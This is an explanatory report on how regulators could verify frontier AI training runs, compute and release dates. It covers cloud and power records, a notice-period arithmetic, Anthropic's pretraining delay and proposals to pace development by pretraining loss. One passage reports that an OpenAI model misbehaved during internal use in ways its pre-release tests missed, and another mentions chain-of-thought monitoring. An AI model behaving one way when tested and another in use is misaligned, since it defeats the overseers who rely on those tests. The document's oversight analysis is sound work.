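# Verifying AI training runs and deployment timelines through disclosure and monitoring

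## What happens between the plan for an AI model and its release, and who can see it?

Verifying AI training runs means checking what a company says about the AI models it is building against evidence that the company does not fully control. Most of these claims are simple, such as that a model is or isn't in training, that its training used a certain amount of computing power, or that nobody will use it before a certain date. Governments mostly have to rely on the companies that build the most capable models, called frontier models, for this information.

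An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT is a very large collection of numbers. A training run is one continuous effort to find good values for those numbers on a cluster of AI chips, usually GPUs, and it tends to last weeks or months. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, summarizes the process in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*: the developer builds a large computer, uses it to pretrain a model on a huge body of data, and then applies other techniques to bring out what the model can do. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage, the model learns to predict text and other data. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the developer gives the model tasks, scores its attempts and adjusts it towards whatever scored well. Pachocki says newer methods can blur the line between these stages, which makes it harder to apply any rule that refers to "the end of training".

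GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a decent example for tracing the stages because OpenAI, its chip supplier and the press all left some record of the model.

### One model, from chips to customers

To train a planned model, a developer first has to find the chips. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, Astra came out of the company's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the size of data centres from the outside, lists Oracle as the site's owner. Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Adds 3GW Compute Capacity in Last 90 Days Alone* reports that OpenAI trained an earlier model, GPT-5.5, there on Oracle's cloud service.

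The cloud provider is the outsider best placed to notice a training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists what providers already record for billing and fraud detection: which chips a customer has and for how many hours, how the chips are connected, and how much power and bandwidth they use. These records should be enough to notice a customer who connects 100,000 chips for three months, but they won't show what the customer is making. Each provider has only its own records, so no outsider has a full set for a developer that owns its machines or splits the work between two clouds.

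The chip seller can also see how much computing power a customer will have, and may know this earlier, but has to guess at the rest of the customer's plans. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* relays a post in which Nvidia's chief executive gave the type and rough number of chips used for Astra and mentioned plans for 400,000 GPUs for what comes next. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) notes that he gave no date for the next run.

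Infobae puts a rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips at about 140 kilowatts, so 100,000 such chips would draw a little under 200 megawatts before cooling. This estimate relies on a press figure, but the order of magnitude should hold. The power company will certainly notice a load that large, though it can't tell from the load alone whether the customer is training a model, serving users or simulating the climate. Members of the public can also estimate a site's power use from satellite and aerial images. Epoch AI explains in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* that it uses such images to measure chillers and cooling towers, infers the site's total power from them, and checks the result against permits and company statements.

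Outsiders learn little more once pretraining starts. On 12 March 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a conference in Washington that the company was training a model at Abilene that he thought would be the best in the world. The web page *GPT 6*, which collects such remarks, includes a guess that he meant GPT-6. That may well be right, but he didn't name the model, and GPT-5.5 was trained at the same site. The public's only evidence of the run was therefore one sentence from Altman, which didn't give the run's size, start date or end date. Infobae gives a figure of 90 to 120 days for Astra's training but cites no source.

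OpenAI's reinforcement learning for Astra continued late into development and around the launch. *Path to Astra* (2026), which OpenAI published two days before releasing the model, describes larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions, including one that the company had held back and then restarted on 28 August. To a cloud provider, these runs would look only like more chip-hours from the same customer. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which EU law requires, dates the latest training data to 6 August, exactly four weeks before release, so some of the training presumably took place in that last month.

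Testing is the first point at which a government can examine the model itself rather than the chips. BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025) describes such testing of earlier OpenAI systems. The UK's AI Security Institute attacked the biological-misuse safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 weekly, using tools unavailable to the public, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two new security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent. Both worked as OpenAI's partners. Ansari notes that the UK institute tests models before release by agreement with developers and has no statutory basis. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official saying in August 2026 that OpenAI had also "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plan to delay Astra's release.

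Internal use, meaning use by the developer's own staff and systems, begins before any customer has access to the model, and it is probably the hardest stage to see. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the launch, describes alignment tests that a model had to pass before internal use, then a period of restricted use before staff could use it more widely as a coding agent. The card gives no dates for this stage. Internal use produces no customer invoice or launch announcement, and a cloud provider would see only that its chips were busy. Outsiders tend to hear about it afterwards, if at all. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published in July, describes a model that had already misbehaved during limited internal use in ways its pre-release tests had not caught. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity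 As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that a chart OpenAI published in November 2026 includes an internal model further along than GPT-6.2. The public knows of that model only because OpenAI plotted it.

On 3 September OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users, outside developers and the cloud services of Microsoft and Amazon to follow over the next days, according to its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. Microsoft and Amazon had to prepare to serve the model, so they presumably knew the date before their customers did. The public also got the two documents already mentioned. According to the EU summary, Astra's training data included more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or piece of a word) and more than a billion images. Neither the summary nor the training section of the system card gives a figure for compute, the number of chips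 or the dates of a run.

### How much computing a run takes

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) that a developer spends on training a model. Outsiders estimate it by multiplying four things:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of one chip × utilisation × seconds

Peak speed is the most FLOP a chip could do in a second. Utilisation is the fraction of that peak that chips reach in practice. They fall short because they lose time waiting for data and for each other.

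Suppose a hypothetical training run uses 100,000 chips at 40% utilisation, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100. Together the chips do 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, or about 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP over 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds). The run passes 10²⁵ FLOP after about 3 days and 10²⁶ after about 29. Legislators have used both figures as thresholds for legal duties.

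An outsider can fill in perhaps half of the formula for Astra. The public figure for the number of chips is "more than 100,000". They belong to a newer generation than the H100, and Epoch AI's figures imply that one recent chip of that generation, the B300, does the work of about 2.5 H100s. With these numbers and Infobae's 90 to 120 days, the illustration gives a result between 8 × 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP. This is not a reliable estimate for Astra, because the duration has no source, the utilisation is a guess, and OpenAI has not said whether all the chips worked for the whole period or whether the count includes reinforcement learning. OpenAI has published no training compute for the model, and there seems to be no official figure for the other closed models of 2026 either (a model is closed if its developer keeps the model's numbers to itself).

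Estimates of the clusters are in much better shape. Epoch AI converts each site's chips into the number of H100s with the same computing capacity, and at the end of November 2026 its five largest sites by that measure were these:

| Data centre | Owner | Power capacity of the computing equipment (MW) | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
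| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

New Carlisle has more power than Abilene but less computing capacity because the two sites use different chips, so a site's power in megawatts gives only a rough estimate of its FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when it was about 80,000 H100 equivalents. By comparison, Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia had about 81,000 in early November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, a dated log of changes to the group's estimates.

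That log also shows how imprecise such estimates can be. Its figure for Abilene doubled from 509,000 to 1,019,000 H100 equivalents between 28 October and 1 November, too fast for construction alone to explain. Epoch AI classes the first half of the increase, to 764,000, as a revision and only the second half as building progress, so the earlier public estimate for one of the most watched sites in the world seems to have been about a third too low.

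A site's capacity also doesn't show how large a training run is, because companies use the same buildings for experiments, training and serving customers, and a run may use only a fraction of the chips. The available information about the size of runs is mostly a trend. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* cites Epoch AI's finding that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. For models since 2018, Epoch AI attributes the growth to more chips per cluster (1.7 times a year), longer runs (1.5 times) and faster chips (1.4 times). Those factors multiply to about 3.6, so they don't fully account for the fivefold growth since 2020.

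### Disclosure, monitoring and verification

Disclosure is information that a developer gives about itself, whether required or voluntary. Monitoring is observation of the developer by someone else, through instruments, records or people. Verification is checking a disclosed claim against evidence that the developer does not fully control.

Suppose a company says it has stopped a training run. This is disclosure, and the only evidence so far is the company's word. A meter at the data centre then shows a drop in power use. This is monitoring, and the drop is consistent with the company's claim, but maintenance or the end of an unrelated job could also explain it. According to Epoch AI, average consumption at these sites is typically 60 to 80% of capacity, partly for such reasons. The claim is verified only when an inspector visits the site and confirms that the job that ended was the run the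 company had declared.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses "declared" for whatever a party reports about its own use of computing power, and splits verification into two jobs. One is to check that the declared uses are what the party says they are. The other is to establish that there are no undeclared uses, whether in a known data centre or a hidden one. The inspector in the example has done only the first job, and only for one run, so the company could still be carrying out a copy of that run in another state.

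Existing rules depend almost entirely on disclosure. Ansari compared the EU's AI Act, a since-revoked American executive order and the UK's voluntary testing, and found that all three relied on compute figures that developers report themselves. None included an independent technical way to check those figures.

### What a regulator may want to know

A regulator may want to know that a training run exists, what it produces, and when someone will use the result. MIRI's *Summary*, a digest of a 2024 Machine Intelligence Research Institute report on how states could police a halt to AI development, covers similar ground, including where the chips are, how their owners use them, and what the resulting models can do. It omits dates, which is reasonable because a state that wants to prevent a run has little use for a launch date, but a domestic regulator who expects the model to be released needs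 one.

A training run takes chips, power, a building and a lot of staff. Several outsiders keep records of these for their own reasons, so monitoring can provide much of the evidence that a run exists.

Outsiders can see very little of what a training run produces. A developer with better methods can get a stronger model out of the same chips in the same number of days, which is why MIRI calls training compute a useful but imperfect proxy for capability. Someone has to test the model to learn what it can do. The tester also needs assurance that the model submitted is the one the run produced, since a developer with something to hide could substitute a weaker one.

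The date when a company will start using a model is a plan, which no instrument can measure. On 7 August 2026, Axios reported that the timing of Astra's release was unclear and could slip; the model was out 27 days later. OpenAI itself quite possibly could not have given a firm date that day. The evidence for a future date is therefore the company's statement, plus any later evidence of whether the company kept to it. A public launch before an agreed date would be public knowledge within the hour, but detecting early use by the company's own engineers would require its access logs or an employee willing to talk.

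## What is it worth to know training and release dates in advance?

Even an uncertain date is useful to people who have to prepare for it. A regulator who learns in October that a developer plans to start a large training run in November has options it will no longer have in April, when the model exists and customers are waiting for it. A full schedule would contain at least five dates: the start of pretraining, its expected end, the first internal use, the first outside access and the public release. Each date helps with different decisions, so a regulator who can get only one or two has to choose carefully.

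### Which decisions each date allows

The start of pretraining is the last chance to object before the developer spends money on the run. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, told investors that training a frontier model can cost many millions of dollars, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). An objection at this stage wouldn't save all of that money. Developers commit to chips and buildings long before a particular run, and if they cancel it, they will use the chips to train or serve another model. EconoTimes puts Anthropic's infrastructure commitments at $900.9 billion. Objecting early probably matters more because a developer with a finished model and a launch plan will fight a delay much harder than one that hasn't started training.

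A start date is also less useful if nobody has the power to act on it. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a law that would require companies to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it, and would let regulators block the training if they found the risks unacceptable. An earlier draft bill from Anthropic was much weaker. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post that is very critical of Anthropic, only the Commerce Department could have gone to court to stop a model under that draft, and it would have needed to show an imminent danger of damage above $1 billion, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. It's hard to see how anyone could prove an imminent risk from a model that doesn't exist yet, so advance notice of a training run would have done almost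 nothing to help a regulator stop it under that bill.

Security checks have the same deadline as objections. Developers save copies of a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) throughout a run, so a thief can steal a copy before the run ends. A half-trained model is worth less than a finished one, but if an inspector arrives after pretraining, the weights may already have been stolen.

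Testers first get a fully pretrained model when pretraining ends, so they need to know the expected date well in advance. A government institute can't find a virologist with a security clearance in two weeks. Testers also need time later, because reinforcement learning can change what the model can do. The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline* relays Amodei's 2024 account of the usual order: months of pretraining, then fine-tuning, then internal tests and outside checks, often with safety groups in the US and the UK. Because outside testers come last in that order, their time is the easiest to cut if an earlier stage overruns and the release date doesn't move.

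For a regulator who worries about losing control of a model, the date of first internal use may matter more than the release date. The model starts to work on the company's own code and systems when internal use begins, and a regulator who knows only the public launch date gets no warning of this. A tester who wants to influence how staff use the model has to finish before internal use begins.

The dates of first outside access and public release matter most to people who defend critical systems such as hospitals and power grids. If a new model is good at finding software flaws, they will want to fix the flaws in their own systems before attackers can use it. Mathur reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and that Amodei thinks this is typical of what AI-driven searches are finding across the industry. A hospital has far fewer engineers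 and would presumably need longer. A developer can help by giving defenders access first, so that they have until the public release to make repairs.

### How much warning each kind of notice gives

Take a hypothetical developer that plans 90 days of pretraining and 60 days of further training, and then releases the model immediately. A regulator who hears of the plan 30 days before pretraining starts has

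30 + 90 + 60 = 180 days

before release. Suppose also that the company's staff start to use the model 30 days after pretraining ends. The same notice then gives a different amount of time for each decision:

| When the regulator gets notice | Days until pretraining starts | Days until first internal use | Days until release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days before pretraining starts | 30 | 150 | 180 |
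| When pretraining ends | None | 30 | 60 |
| At release | None | None | None |

The figure of 180 days somewhat overstates the benefit of early notice. For the first 120 days, nobody has a fully pretrained model to test, so early notice gives testers no more time with it than notice at the end of pretraining would. The regulator does gain four months to hire people, build tests and negotiate access. If 60 days of testing looks too short, the regulator can also say so while the developer can still easily change its plans.

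Whether 60 days is too short depends on the work. The clearest documented case is a review by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. According to Tech Trenches, METR worked inside Anthropic for 78 days, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and reported on 5 November, 85 days after it started. If 78 days of work began at the end of pretraining, it would finish 18 days after the hypothetical model's release.

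The comparison is loose, because METR was studying the company more than any one model. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, describes researchers who went through internal data and interviewed staff to estimate how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Reviewers can do much of this work during pretraining. With 180 days' notice, a review like METR's could start at once and end 102 days before release, leaving the last 60 days to test the model itself. Comparable start and end dates for government tests are hard to find. The British institute attacked ChatGPT Agent's safeguards weekly, which shows that a single week with the model wouldn't be enough, because some testing happens in rounds, with time in between for the developer to make repairs.

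The 60 days of further training are an assumption too, and real gaps vary a lot. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, about seven months later. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October 2026 that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June. With gaps this long, notice at the end of pretraining would leave plenty of time before release, but it might leave little before internal use, which can begin at any point in the gap.

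### Anthropic's next model

The best-documented change to a training schedule so far is a delay at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. The company first disclosed it to investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October. American law requires this document before a company sells shares to the public. According to NDTV's syndicated report *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, the filing's section on risks says that Anthropic put off pretraining a new frontier base model for more than a month to strengthen its protection against theft of weights and other intellectual property. Neither NDTV's report nor the wording that Tech Trenches quotes from the filing gives the month the run was due to start.

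NDTV called this a halt or a pause in training in its headline and opening sentence, although the article goes on to describe a delay. A regulator would need to know which it was because a paused run, unlike one that hasn't started, has left a partly trained model on the company's machines, where its weights could be stolen.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) argued for slower AI development and set out principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wrote that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January", citing the security of the weights and the quality of the model's alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend). He added that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision. StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces the passage about the delay in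 the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

The essay also contained qualifications that most headlines left out. According to a footnote reported by Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, smaller-scale research was continuing, and Amodei expected it to recover some of the lost time, though far from all of it. Amodei would extend the delay if Anthropic's progress on safety and security didn't satisfy him by January. Rojas notes that the company named no model and gave no launch date. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, led with a different measure from the same essay, a pause in the general release of new frontier models. Models Anthropic had already released stayed on sale.

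The original November date seems not to have been public before the essay. Tech Trenches states flatly that nobody outside the company had seen it. A blogger can't know that, since Anthropic may have told a government agency or a business partner privately, but the public record fits the claim. If the date was not public, people outside the company who hadn't been told privately first learned of the plan to start pretraining in November on November 30, when Anthropic announced that it wouldn't start that month.

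This makes the length of the delay hard to pin down. A move from November to January could be anything from 32 days (30 November to 1 January) to 91 days (1 November to 31 January). Amodei's "at least six weeks" rules out anything under 42 days. If the delay was exactly six weeks, Anthropic can't have planned to start before 20 November. The filing and the essay may not even describe the same delay. Tech Trenches treats them as the same, which is the natural reading because both concern a new frontier model and the theft of weights, but "more than a month" in a filing from October could in principle refer to an earlier postponement. A schedule that gave both the original and the revised start dates would have settled this.

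Within hours of StanislavKrym's post, a commenter, Archimedes, asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and be about to spend the time and chips on later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Jacob Young replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake pause after such a public statement. RogerDearnaley pointed to other sacrifices Anthropic had made, including the transfer of researchers to safety work. Mathur puts the number transferred at more than 100 employees, on top of dozens who had moved earlier.

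Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk. That is a good argument, so the delay is probably real. The argument is weaker support for the delay's length, because the filing committed the company only to "more than a month". Outsiders never saw the original plan, so they can't say how far Anthropic departed from it.

Suppose Anthropic had instead given a regulator 30 days' notice of a start in mid-November. The regulator would have had the plan by mid-October and could have asked about the security of the weights, which Anthropic itself found inadequate. The company would then have reported the move to January as a change to an existing entry. The notice would have put the original start date on record before the delay, though it would not have proved that the chips stood idle or did other work. Steven Adler, a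 former OpenAI employee who cofounded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, made a similar request in September, after an earlier round of pauses. Fortune (2026) quotes him asking for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down.

### What Washington did in June and July 2026

The US government spent the summer of 2026 trying to learn about new models earlier. Its first step, an executive order that President Trump signed in June, came late in the development schedule, asking developers for access to frontier models before their wider release. Stan (2026), in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*, describes the order as a retreat from an earlier draft with a much longer review window, after months of infighting over who should run the process.

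On 2 July, Stan relayed a Financial Times report that the government was negotiating voluntary standards with the companies and might announce them within a week. The standards would set benchmarks and timelines for advanced models and clarify who could access them in the United States and abroad. The plan to clarify access suggests that officials saw first outside access as a separate step from public release, which makes sense if they wanted some users to have a model before others.

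Early access of this kind gives a regulator the model itself, not just a date. But the regulator's time to prepare and test begins only when there is a model to hand over. In the hypothetical schedule, that leaves 60 days at most, and fewer if the developer waits until further training is nearly done. An agency that first hears of a model when it receives it also has to build its test team during that time. Because early access was voluntary under the order, a developer under pressure to launch could offer a shorter window, or none.

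### The case against detailed schedules

Developers have decent reasons not to disclose their dates. The simplest is that the dates will often be wrong. Anthropic planned to release a model called Opus 3.5 in 2024, but by that November Amodei would say only that it would arrive "at some point", The Decoder reported. OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September 2026 over safety concerns raised by its own researchers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model*. A regulator who had booked a test team or warned hospitals about either launch would have wasted some effort. Worse, a developer that has promised a date might rush to meet it.

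Most of this trouble comes from asking for one exact day. A developer could instead file a range for the start of pretraining and an earliest date for internal use and for release. It can keep to an earliest date by waiting, whereas it may miss an expected date in good faith. Delays also do much less harm than dates that arrive early. If the hypothetical developer starts six weeks late and keeps the rest of its plan, the regulator's 180 days become 222 and some staff sit idle. If the developer skips half of the further training, the regulator loses 30 days that it may have needed for tests. So a duty to update should be strictest for dates that are moved earlier, perhaps with a fresh notice period before the new date can take effect.

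Securities law already allows companies to disclose incomplete dates. The first page of Anthropic's registration statement leaves the share price blank and gives the date of sale only as "as soon as practicable" after the registration takes effect. It warns that the information is incomplete and may change, and that nobody may sell the shares before the registration takes effect. Trading began 24 days after the public filing. Because of this restriction on sales, the vague date did little harm. Without a similar restriction on training, the accuracy of the scheduled dates would matter much more.

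The effect on rivals is harder to judge. Amodei calls six weeks a substantial delay because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and Anthropic warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. If OpenAI had known in October that Anthropic was about to lose six weeks, it might have sped up to take advantage of the delay, or it might have felt safe enough to slow down too. Which is more likely probably depends on how close the race is and whether the rivals believe the notice. Anthropic did eventually announce the delay, so it presumably thought the competitive disadvantage was bearable, at least when the announcement gave no exact dates.

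A leaked schedule could also help thieves by revealing when the most valuable weights will exist and when a company's security staff will be busiest. The usual answer is confidential filing, and Amodei's proposal leans that way. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, companies would share key sensitive material with independent evaluators or regulators but wouldn't necessarily have to publish it.

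Anthropic's share sale is a fair test of how well confidential filing works. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The company could then work through the agency's review for almost five months before it published anything. The filing didn't stay completely confidential, since NDTV's report compares the public version with a confidential filing "seen by Reuters". The report doesn't explain how Reuters saw it, and bankers, lawyers or company staff are as likely a source as the regulator. Leaks become more likely as more people see a filing, so an agency that receives training schedules should probably limit who can read them and not ask for details it doesn't need, such as which building will hold the weights.

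Telling a regulator also adds less risk than it first appears to, because chip suppliers, cloud providers and power companies already know part of a developer's plans. A filed schedule would still be a better target for a thief than their records, because it would put all the dates in one place.

Dates also matter to investors now that one of the developers is a listed company. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's essay. The essay doesn't explain the whole rise because, as Tech Trenches points out, an index provider was adding the shares that day and index funds had to buy them. But an official who knew in advance of a six-week delay or an early release could plausibly make money from it. An agency that holds training schedules would need rules against its staff trading on them, as financial regulators have.

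### Competition law and the risk of blame

Competition law is a particular obstacle when developers share schedules with each other. In the United States and the European Union, it is illegal for rivals to agree to limit what they produce. Courts and authorities can treat an exchange of future production plans as evidence of such an agreement, and EU authorities can sometimes treat the exchange itself as an offence. If two AI companies swapped their pretraining dates and then both waited until spring, they would look much like two manufacturers conspiring to hold back a product, even if safety was their only motive. Amodei (2026) concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. He is presumably referring to competition law.

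Separate filings with a government agency avoid most of this difficulty. Each company reports its own plans because the law requires it, and none receives a rival's dates. The agency can then notice that three large runs will start in the same month and plan its testing to match. But a confidential register won't protect companies that agree among themselves to slow down. They would need an exemption or a law that sets the pace for everyone.

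The regulator also has reason to be wary of a schedule, because it can be blamed for not acting on it. If a model causes an accident after the agency has had its release date on file for six months, the agency can't plead ignorance, and journalists and legislators will ask why it didn't intervene. Officials who foresee this may object to too many runs, or quietly prefer not to know about them. Developers may be tempted to present the agency's silence as approval.

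Securities regulators have long handled this problem with a notice, which appears on the first page of Anthropic's registration statement. It states that no regulator has approved or disapproved of the shares or judged whether the prospectus is accurate, and that claiming otherwise is a criminal offence. An AI regulator could attach the same kind of notice to a training schedule, so that a filed date would mean only that the agency had received it. This would deal with developers who exaggerate. It would give less protection to an agency that had the power to block a run and chose not to, so the risk of blame would grow under the stronger law Amodei proposes.

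## Which quantities should developers report?

To judge how much attention a training run deserves, an agency needs some measure of how capable the model is likely to be, as well as the run's dates. Researchers and companies have mostly discussed three measures: training compute, pretraining loss (how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen), and the share of AI research that AI systems do themselves. Compute is the easiest to check, but it has become a poor guide to capability. The other two are closer to what a regulator cares about, but a company can much more easily skew them in its own favour.

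### Training compute

A developer can estimate a run's compute before the run starts, because it knows how many chips it has booked and for how long. The main uncertainty is utilisation, which the developer can estimate from earlier runs. If it expects 40% utilisation and gets 30%, the run uses a quarter less compute than estimated, which is a small error compared with the yearly growth in compute for frontier runs. An auditor can also compare the total with cloud providers' billing records.

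Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, so a model with a given level of capability can eventually fall below a fixed compute threshold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, estimated how quickly algorithms have become more efficient. Its estimates were higher than those in earlier work but broadly consistent with them. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by two thirds each year (an invented rate). A model that takes 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 3 × 10²⁶ next year, 10²⁶ the year after, and about 3 × 10²⁵ the year after that, which is well below a threshold of 10²⁶.

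*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 4 December 2026 Anthropic's cofounder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Many took far less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report. Faisal adds that outsiders had assumed much larger figures. If the disclosure is accurate, a legal threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would already miss most of the year's models from one of the leading developers. But companies have an interest in being under a threshold, and neither report makes clear whether the figure includes reinforcement learning, so an auditor should probably check it before anyone relies on it.

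A developer can easily add reinforcement learning to the compute total, but a FLOP of reinforcement learning may add much more or much less capability than a FLOP of pretraining. Epoch AI tracks capability with an index that combines many tests into one score. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, first appeared in September 2024. Since then, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this kind of reasoning. Epoch AI also notes that progress sped up around the time developers turned to reasoning models and put more effort into reinforcement learning. The timing doesn't prove that these changes caused the speedup, but it makes a single total for all training stages hard to interpret.

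When a developer distills a model, training it on the outputs of a stronger one, the new model's compute figure also leaves out the compute someone else used to build the stronger model. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are 6 to 7 months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow so closely. Distillation accounts for only part of that difference, which also reflects copied methods, shared training tasks and stolen secrets. All of these let a developer reach a given capability with less compute of its own.

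Training compute also leaves out the compute a model uses later, when people run it. A reasoning model often does better on a hard problem if it can work for longer, so the same model may be much more capable for a customer with a large budget. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that governments were basing their AI laws on the assumption that more capable AI comes from larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to reasoning. That warning has held up well. He also thought pretraining might be reaching its limits, but at OpenAI, at least, it improved sharply in 2026.

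### Pretraining loss

The evidence for that improvement is pretraining loss. Before each token of a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The developer looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that did come next, takes the logarithm, and averages over the text:

loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Here N is the number of tokens, p₁ is the probability the model gave to the correct first token, and so on. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0, and one that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. Developers measure loss on held-out text, which is text they kept out of training.

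On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of its models since GPT-3.5, under the name log-perplexity. Companies normally guard these figures closely. Assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as in the formula, they translate into the following typical probabilities for the correct token (the geometric mean):

| Model | Loss | Typical probability | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
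| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |

OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year before it got the results at 0.76. Pachocki expects further large changes between 0.68 and 0.70, but writes that he doesn't know what they will be. He proposes that developers agree on common limits, based on loss "and other measurements", and promise not to cross a limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which overseers read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He doesn't say where the first limit should be or who would judge whether a company had met the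 milestone.

A clear advantage of limiting loss rather than compute is that the limit still applies to a company that reaches a given loss, such as 0.70, with half the usual chips. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who prefers loss for this reason, since more efficient use of compute seems to account for much of the recent speed-up in AI research.

Pachocki concedes that loss has several weaknesses. It doesn't correspond to any task people care about, it doesn't measure chain-of-thought reasoning, and its lowest possible value is unknown because some of any text is unpredictable. If the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's test were 0.60 (an invented figure), the drop from 0.99 to 0.91 would have removed about a fifth of the avoidable error, while a smaller drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove more than a third of what remained. A regulator who saw the curve flatten might therefore relax at the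 wrong time.

Outsiders also can't repeat the test behind the published curve. OpenAI measured loss on a fixed snapshot of its own codebase, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Pachocki left out GPT-2 and GPT-3 because their training data makes code a poor test of them, which shows how much the choice of text can matter. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it's possible.

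### Anthropic's reply

Twelve days later, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve, which runs from Claude 1 to its latest internal models. Each company measures loss on its own text and in its own units, so readers can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights.

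Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three problems with basing a limit on it. According to IT之家's and Faisal's accounts of his essay, he objects that reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its loss, that companies could manipulate the measure, and that a limit on pretraining alone could push them to do riskier training afterwards.

His best evidence for the first objection comes from OpenAI's own models. Anthropic scores models on an internal version of Epoch AI's index, and the results, as IT之家 reports them, barely follow the loss:

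| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A loss limit of 0.88 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. These scores come from a company with a stake in the argument, but they are unlikely to be far off, because Epoch AI's public index gives similar figures for o1 (about 143) and o3 (about 147).

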